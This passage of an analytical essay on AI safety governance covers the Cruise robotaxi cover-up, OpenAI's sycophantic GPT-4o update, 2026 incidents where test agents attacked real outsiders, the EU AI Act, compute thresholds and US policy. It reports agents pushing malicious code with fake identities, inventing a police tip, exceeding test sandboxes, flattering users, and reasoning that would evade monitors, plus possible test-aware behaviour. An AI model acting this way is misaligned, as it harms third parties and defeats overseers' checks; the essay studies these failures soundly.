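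Kroll and colleagues don't really answer this. They reject the idea that AI is so new that safety work has to start from scratch, and they decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future systems. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company without being instructed to, so the problem isn't entirely hypothetical. Dobbe acknowledges that risks become harder to manage as AI systems grow more autonomous, but he doesn't explain how to control a system that works against its controllers.

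Safety regulators have always had to control companies, which pursue goals of their own. Boeing knew what the FAA wanted to see and withheld information from it. Surprise inspections, protection for whistleblowers and independent sources of evidence help against people who hide things. Some of these methods may also help against deceptive models, though they will help less if the models are much cleverer than the inspectors.

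The objection shows that organisational care can't replace a missing alignment method. But until researchers find a method, somebody has to decide whether to release a model without one, and AECL and Boeing both made that kind of decision badly. An engineer who thinks alignment is far from solved therefore has more reason than an optimistic colleague to care who can stop a release.

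## AI failures traced to company decisions

Three AI failures are well enough documented to show who could have stopped them. A driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025, and AI agents acted against real people during tests in 2026. The organisations responsible wrote or paid for much of the evidence, so it is most believable where those organisations admit fault.

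### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise called its car's collision with a pedestrian unavoidable, but a software fault caused the car to drag her afterward. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, according to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. Instead of making an emergency stop, the car therefore tried to pull over, which is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when someone is underneath.

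GM and Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what Cruise had told officials, and the firm produced a 195-page report (Smart Cities Dive). More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play the officials a 45-second video and let them see for themselves, but they saw only part of it, which Cruise blamed on a poor internet connection (Electrek, 2024). The employees in the meetings did not tell the officials what the missing part showed.

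The law firm Quinn Emanuel said that relying on a video instead of telling regulators the facts was "a fundamentally flawed approach". Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the firm's other criticisms, including poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Cruise's distrust of regulators contributed to its taxis carrying passengers for three weeks after the incident, even though the taxis still had the same fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended the company's driverless permits only on 24 October.

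The lawyers concluded that nobody at Cruise had meant to deceive the regulators. GM and Cruise were paying them, so that finding deserves less weight than their criticisms of the company. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The federal road-safety agency had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle California's allegations of a cover-up, which could have brought a fine of up to $1.5 million. Cruise eventually paid $112,500.

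Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software that controls how they respond after a collision. GM replaced Cruise's management, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the taxi business, citing the cost and the competition.

Better software alone would probably have prevented the dragging. The engineers could fix how the car responded to a collision, but they couldn't make the company tell regulators the truth. Honest reporting would not have helped the woman, who was already hurt by the time there was anything to report, but it could have protected other pedestrians during those three weeks. Hiding a fault also makes it harder for other engineers to learn from it.

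### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it much more prone to flatter and agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got them.

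The model's flattery came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scored its answers with several reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The certification of the 737 MAX had the same weakness of evaluating changes separately.

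Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of people who tried the new version liked it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with each model to see how it behaved reported that this one "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had produced a test that a new version had to pass.

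OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' unease outweighed good metrics. It went with the metrics, and later described this as "the wrong call". Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was, since testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. But an earlier decision had already made a launch more likely. OpenAI let bad results block a launch mainly when they came from tests of what a malicious user could do. It used tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception and hallucination, more to track progress, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could pass the tests most likely to block its launch.

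OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. No regulator or court could have done anything useful so quickly, so the response shows the engineers' preference for running code at its best, although OpenAI had discovered the fault by releasing the update to everybody.

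OpenAI's explanation changed within three days. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised mostly technical remedies, such as better training and more guardrails. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was "delighted" with the second account and compared it to a good report on a service outage, in which engineers explain what failed and why nobody caught it. The second account described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway. Under the new company rules it promised, problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the numbers looked good, expert testers' opinions would count for more, and some updates would go first to volunteers.

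A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault, and researchers outside OpenAI had been publishing such tests since at least 2022. The company had no rule requiring anyone to run one and act on the result. This is some evidence against the claim that technical work must come first, because here the technique was ahead of the rules for using it. It is weak evidence for legislation, though. Few legislators in early 2025 would have thought to require a test for flattery, and a general duty to test for foreseeable harm would have left OpenAI to decide whether flattery counted.

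OpenAI also has to enforce the new rules on itself. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether customers are pleased, which matters to any business, so the company will always be tempted to launch an update that people like in trials.

### Agents under test, July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that AI agents took outside the exercise, against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, a tactic similar to the one used in the XZ Utils backdoor. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no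 resulting harm.

The agents began doing this on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They learned of the problem from general monitoring of the institute's systems, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the exercise.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking, to find out what a capable attacker could do with each model. These arrangements were common among testers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It already controlled network access closely in all its other evaluations. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look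 impossible by legitimate means.

AISI had no product to sell and no competitors, so commercial pressure can't explain its mistake. The mistake should worry anyone who expects tests to become careful once a government runs them.

#### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic made similar mistakes. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment online. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

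Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. The best known began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip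 saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, eleven weeks after the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip and that it doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. The police called the delay unacceptable.

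The model should not have invented a witness. But Anthropic didn't need a breakthrough in alignment to foresee that a program filling in forms on random live websites would eventually fill in one that mattered, or to check within a few days what the program had sent. Anthropic considers the practical effects of these cases minimal, which seems fair, though it was lucky that the tip was so vague. A tip with a plausible name and address could have sent detectives to somebody's home.

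Both organisations then changed how they test. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built after the July incidents. The classifier blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards were adequate. Outside investigators are reviewing transcripts from both organisations.

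#### The case for a technical explanation

Open internet access let the agents reach strangers, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. Five of the seven models in AISI's July exercise attacked no strangers under the same conditions. Those five had fewer runs combined than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so AISI needed a larger comparison.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 different simulated hacking exercises, repeating each exercise several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider who had nothing to do with the task.

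| Model | Developer | Runs | Share that tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

All the models faced the same exercises with their hacking filters off, so the large differences must come mostly from the models. Anthropic's later models attacked in at most 1% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. If better training caused that drop, it did more than any new procedure could, because the improvement applies wherever the model is used.

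Nobody can be sure that training made the newer Anthropic models behave better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer models mentioned one much more often, so they may have held back only because they suspected a test. AISI says it can't separate the two explanations.

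OpenAI's newer models attacked more often. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it gave up on attacks mainly because of practical obstacles, so this may reflect weaker abilities more than better values. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it reasoned that its results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed it was on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside its instructions. Newer models are therefore not automatically better behaved, and AISI warns that attacks could become more frequent as models get more capable, unless developers solve the underlying alignment problems.

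A simple misunderstanding does not seem to explain Mythos 5's attack, though the model often described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the July incident with simulated replies in place of the real internet. A long-running agent works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited that summary to include up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person.

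They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The result supports both sides. A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks and would have taken AISI almost no effort, so failing to give one probably mattered. But a model that sometimes attacks a stranger after reading an instruction not to has a fault that careful managers can't correct. The test may exaggerate that fault a little, since people usually put such limits in the original instructions, not in a summary.

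The model's reasoning also weakened one of the organisation's defences. Mythos 5's reasoning relied on bad evidence that the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured carrying on. In one of its incidents, Anthropic found that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged the model, because the false reasoning made the attack look acceptable. An organisation that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs that reasoning to be honest, and making it honest is a technical problem.

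A reliably aligned model would have prevented the July attacks, even with open internet access and no filters, but nobody had such a model. UK AISI already had network controls that could have kept its agents away from strangers, but had not applied them to this exercise. For tests, cutting off internet access is the better immediate remedy because it works however badly the model behaves. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) adopts that principle for the institute's own evaluations.

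The same remedy helps much less once a company releases a model, because people want agents that can send messages, fill in forms and change code on live systems. Developers can limit which systems an agent reaches and ask a person to approve risky steps, but each limit makes the product slower or less useful. The more freedom customers give their agents, the more safety will depend on how the models behave when nobody is there to stop them.

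## AI rules that came late or aimed at the wrong thing

The EU's AI Act is a strong example for engineers who think law moves too slowly to make AI safe. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and some of its main rules will not apply until August 2028.

Governments can hire testers and resist lobbyists, so delays caused by short staffing or lobbying are reasons to govern better. Only delays that would have happened anyway, because of the way laws have to be made, support the claim that policy can't work.

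### The EU AI Act

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mostly by use. It would have banned a few uses and put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. This approach suits a program built for one job better than it suits ChatGPT, because the same model can write a poem, screen a CV or help with a cyberattack, and its developer doesn't know in advance which it will do. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.

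The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out that this was just before 2 August, when companies would otherwise have had to comply.

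| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement, including fines for those developers | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the 2024 Act |
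| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The legal duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added to the EU AI Act during negotiations, took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release, while the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed in 2021 still don't apply. The law did adapt to a technology its drafters hadn't planned for, but slowly compared with the pace of AI development.

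The EU took 39 months to get the AI Act from proposal to published law. Companies lobbied over the text, as they do over most EU laws, but engineers are right that part of the delay came from the legislative process itself. A law that binds 27 countries needs the agreement of most of their governments and of the Parliament, which would have taken a long time even without lobbying.

The postponement had other causes, including late technical standards. The high-risk rules set general goals, and the standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how a company manages quality, came out in October 2026, and the bodies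 are still working on the rest.

The European Commission also blamed member states that were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the Act. Even the rules that now apply may go unenforced for a while, because enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the law that postponed the rules, legislators called on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that the office had too few.

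Late authorities are a failure of administration. The late standards are more awkward for the engineers, because technical experts write standards and the legislators had already finished their part. The committees may just have been slow, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to specify in detail what makes, say, a recruitment system accurate and fair enough. That would support the claim that technical work should come first, but it wouldn't show that the law does harm.

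In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the problem is the EU AI Act's rules themselves. She criticises the Act for overregulating and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real, and thinks they only gave the EU more time. If she is right, the Act would still be a bad law even after the standards arrive.

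The EU can move faster than the Act's history suggests. It passed the postponement in about eight months, although a delay is much easier to agree on than a new law. The same amendment added the ban on sexual images, which took effect less than five months after publication. The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems that will foreseeably make them, unless the developer has taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

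The legislators gave examples of precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but left the choice to developers. They tied "adequate" to the state of the art, so developers will have to do more as techniques improve. This keeps the requirement from becoming outdated, as laws that specify a technique usually do. But developers can't be sure what is reasonable until a regulator or court decides, particularly if they publish their weights and can't repair the copies.

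### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could do harm on a very large scale. They have to test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Legislators chose to identify these models by the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out this figure before training begins, and more computation has usually produced more capable models.

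A common estimate of the figure is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, but it is usually close enough to show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold.

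DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a third of the EU's threshold, but on many benchmarks the model came close to the best American models of its day. California's SB 1047 would have set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, leaving the model even further below it.

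DeepSeek-V3 stayed below the EU's threshold partly because of its design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. Counting all of them would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold, but the correct count excludes idle parameters because they do no arithmetic. This design lets developers make a model more capable without using many more operations. Because computation is expensive, engineers are paid to reduce the same quantity that the EU uses for its test.

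The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses when answering. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they reply, and each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion operations for a model like DeepSeek-V3. A 500-token reply takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning first makes the total about a hundred times larger and may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, but it doesn't change the amount of computation used in training.

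Any training that teaches a model to reason this way counts towards the threshold, but the computation a customer later uses for reasoning, or for running a thousand copies of the model on one task, does not. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the developer can't know before release how much computation a determined customer will pay for.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A university laboratory shouldn't have to prove that its small model is harmless, and officials with limited time should start with the biggest projects. Tests can then show what those models can do. The EU's threshold is also easier to correct than most numbers in a law. The Commission can add a model that falls below it, a developer can argue that a model above it isn't dangerous, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

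This is a good defence of a threshold if somebody also checks the models below it. A threshold that catches too many models wastes some testers' time, but a dangerous model that it misses may go untested. The Commission can add smaller models only if its staff notice them, which the shortage of experts at the AI Office makes less likely.

### The United States in June and July 2026

The US government tried to measure the danger directly after Anthropic alarmed officials in April 2026 by announcing that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected.

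The surviving draft order proposed a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government up to 90 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch President Trump sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in flight. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow America down.

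Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The published text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits government access to 30 days. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order rules out any mandatory licence and gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme.

The phone call delayed the order by only 12 days. Lobbying probably had more effect on its contents. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90-day period to 14 days. A shorter period was reasonable to argue for, because six models had recently come out within three months and the government might not have had enough testers to keep up.

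Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to get the models back the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

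OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, the company instead gave the model to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps add up to a licence Congress never authorised. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August but refused to publish them. The details were still secret in October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the scheme covers.

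Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and is openly hostile to Trump, but his main objection would apply to any president. If nobody can see the standard, an official can hold back one company's model and approve a rival's for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. He still accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

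The government has a reason for some of the secrecy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a published test of hacking ability could reveal what American agencies know about attacking and defending computers. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for appeal. Secrecy also has technical drawbacks, as the Clipper chip showed.

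The Commerce Department acted about as fast as any engineer could want, but it published no standard, so outsiders can't check whether the two models were too dangerous on 12 June or safe enough on 30 June. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already criticised the June order for relying on broad presidential discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Ordinary rulemaking is slow partly because officials have to publish a draft, read the objections and defend the final rule in court, which is the closest the law comes to debugging.

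PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry were yearning for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a government without an orderly process would improvise one under pressure and overreach. The export controls came 17 days later, when Trump had signed the order but the agencies hadn't yet designed the process.

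A partly deliberate shortage of expertise made this worse. Most of the government's experts in testing advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that can advise but can't block a release. In April the office got a new head, Collin Burns, who had led OpenAI's experiment on weak supervisors and had since worked at Anthropic. The White House pushed him out four days later because of the Anthropic job. In June, officials reportedly told the office to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who can test models work outside the agencies with the power to act. Regulating AI by law doesn't require this separation.

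### Autonomous weapons

Treaties can take much longer than statutes or orders. Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2023 they gave a group of experts in Geneva three years to work on what an agreement might contain. They did not agree to develop rules until November 2026, after the group had reported, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be binding.

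The need for consensus was a bigger obstacle than a lack of support. By November 2025, 46 countries had declared the text under discussion good enough to begin negotiating from, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. But Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that the expert group had to work by consensus, which lets a few determined governments hold up all the others. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting.

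Some of the governments with the strongest armed forces want these weapons, and they were the main opponents of a treaty, rather than companies. Better staffing wouldn't have helped much. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so in this case the delay does come from the law itself. Engineers are right to expect little from a treaty that the most important countries oppose.

Consensus isn't always slow, though. In 1995, countries banned blinding laser weapons under the same convention, before armies had begun to use them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites that ban as proof that acting early works. But lasers were an easier case because few armies would mind giving them up. Governments badly want advanced AI, which makes it more like autonomous weapons than blinding lasers.

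Engineering can't solve the problem either, because making a weapon better at hitting its owner's intended targets doesn't settle whether an army should be allowed to use it.

### China's rules on AI companions

China regulated AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, lover or relative, in about seven months. The internet regulator and its partner agencies published a draft in December 2025 and a final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or family member, or to show them content that could trigger extreme emotions or lead them to imitate dangerous behaviour. Companies must provide separate modes for different age groups, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service.

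AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how the agencies considerably narrowed the rules between the draft and the final version. The draft applied to all human-like AI, but the final rules apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and they exempt tutoring programs and office assistants. The narrower scope was sensible, since a mathematics tutor with a friendly voice poses little danger.

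Another change is harder to defend. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules require only that the company take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, who may not see a message sent overnight for hours. The original duty might have been unworkable, though, because companies would have struggled to keep enough trained people on call for millions of users. Chinese regulators, too, softened their rules in ways that suited the industry, even though they didn't need anyone's vote.

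It is too early to tell whether the rules protect children, but they show that regulators can issue binding AI rules while a product is still fairly new. The agencies could act quickly because they already had the power to issue such rules without asking a legislature. Democracies also give agencies such powers, but companies there can sue more easily, which slows rules down and sometimes stops a bad one.

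China hasn't passed a general AI law, however. In April 2026, the month its companion rules became final, two articles in Chinese state media argued that a single AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. American engineers make the same argument. In China, this concern weighed against a broad law but didn't prevent the narrow companion rules. The EU's quick ban on sexual images was also narrow. Much of the delay that engineers blame on law may come from trying to regulate all of AI at once.

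Narrow rules also have a serious weakness. Regulators could write these two quickly because the harm was already visible and almost nobody defended it. A government that waits for the same clarity about AI-designed weapons, or about models that escape human control, may get it only after a disaster.

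## How better safety techniques can leave the risk unchanged

Suppose researchers invent a method that removes 90% of the risk from any AI system trained with it. Half of all developers adopt it, and they apply it correctly 70% of the time. If every developer poses the same risk, and applying the method incorrectly gives no protection, it removes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315, or about 32%, of the total risk.

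Engineers mostly work on the first of those numbers. Raising it from 90% to 99% would bring the total risk removed to about 35%, while raising adoption from 50% to 90% of developers would bring it to about 57%. The assumption that developers pose equal risk is also generous to the method, because careful developers are more likely to adopt it and may have posed less risk to begin with. If the half who adopted it accounted for only a fifth of the risk, the method would remove about 13% of the total.

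Distrust of policy can hurt alignment mainly by leading engineers to treat adoption as somebody else's job, so that even an excellent method may protect hardly anyone. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 and the UK AI Security Institute both had safeguards available that they didn't use. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warns AI researchers that the benefit of any technical field, including alignment, depends on how people apply it.

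### Spending safety on speed

Even if everyone adopts a method and uses it well, developers may respond by taking more risks. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how. A developer chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, where 1 is as fast as its chips and staff allow. Speed stands for anything risky that brings an advantage, such as launching early or giving agents more freedom. The developer gains b·v, but with probability k·v² it causes a disaster that costs it L. Its expected payoff is

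b·v − L·k·v².

A little more speed adds to the gain at the rate b and to the expected loss at the rate 2kLv. The developer does best where the two are equal, at v = b/(2kL), or at full speed if that formula gives more than 1. A better safety technique lowers k. With b = 1 and L = 10, the results are:

| Danger of speed (k) | Legal limit on speed | Speed chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
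| 0.2 | None | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | None | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625% |
| 0.05 | None | 1 | 5% |
| 0.025 | None | 1 | 2.5% |

A safety technique that halves k from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the risk, because the developer goes twice as fast. The developer's expected payoff also doubles, so speeding up makes sense for the developer, but a disaster would hurt many people who got none of the gain. If a law holds the speed at 0.25, the same technique halves the risk. Without the technique, the law would have changed nothing, because the developer had already chosen that speed.

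When k is 0.05, the developer is already at full speed and can't go any faster, so halving k halves the risk, from 5% to 2.5%, without a speed limit. A developer that starts with k at 0.2 can also reach this point, but its risk climbs from 1.25% to 5% as k falls to 0.05. The risk returns to 1.25% only when k reaches 0.0125, a sixteenfold improvement in technique.

The doubling depends on the assumption that each added unit of speed is worth as much as the last. If each doubling of speed were worth the same amount instead, the developer would speed up enough to cancel the whole improvement, leaving the risk unchanged. If the gains diminished faster than that, the risk would fall, but by less than half. So a better technique can easily lose much of its benefit to speed, but it increases the risk only under fairly special conditions.

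Raising L, the developer's loss from a disaster, has a different effect. With k at 0.2, if liability law doubled that loss to 20 and the developer could afford to pay it, the developer would halve its speed and the risk would fall to about 0.3%.

### How fast companies are going now

The leading companies look fairly close to full speed in training. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop when safeguards weren't ready, partly because its competitors would carry on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic reports that demand for computing power has exceeded its supply. But this shortage doesn't prove that the company is going as fast as it can, because the same filing describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so it could move chips from safety research or customers to building stronger models. In November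 it delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which a company at full speed would not do.

Release decisions look more like the case in which the developer holds back. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so better filters will presumably mean an earlier release. Companies also limit what agents may do on live systems, and they have strong commercial reasons to loosen those limits as agents become more trustworthy. Better techniques probably reduce risk in training even without many rules, but in release, companies are likely to use part of the improvement to move faster.

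Researchers could test whether companies use safety improvements to move faster by comparing those that adopt a better safety method with similar companies that don't. If the adopters then launch sooner, shorten their tests or give agents more access, they are using the improvement this way. If launch dates depend on chip deliveries regardless of safeguards, the companies are already moving as fast as they can. Outsiders would need records of internal decisions to do this well, and companies publish few of them.

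### Races between developers

The developer in the small model has no rivals, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much teams mind losing to a rival whose AI works. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they mind a rival's success as much as a disaster.

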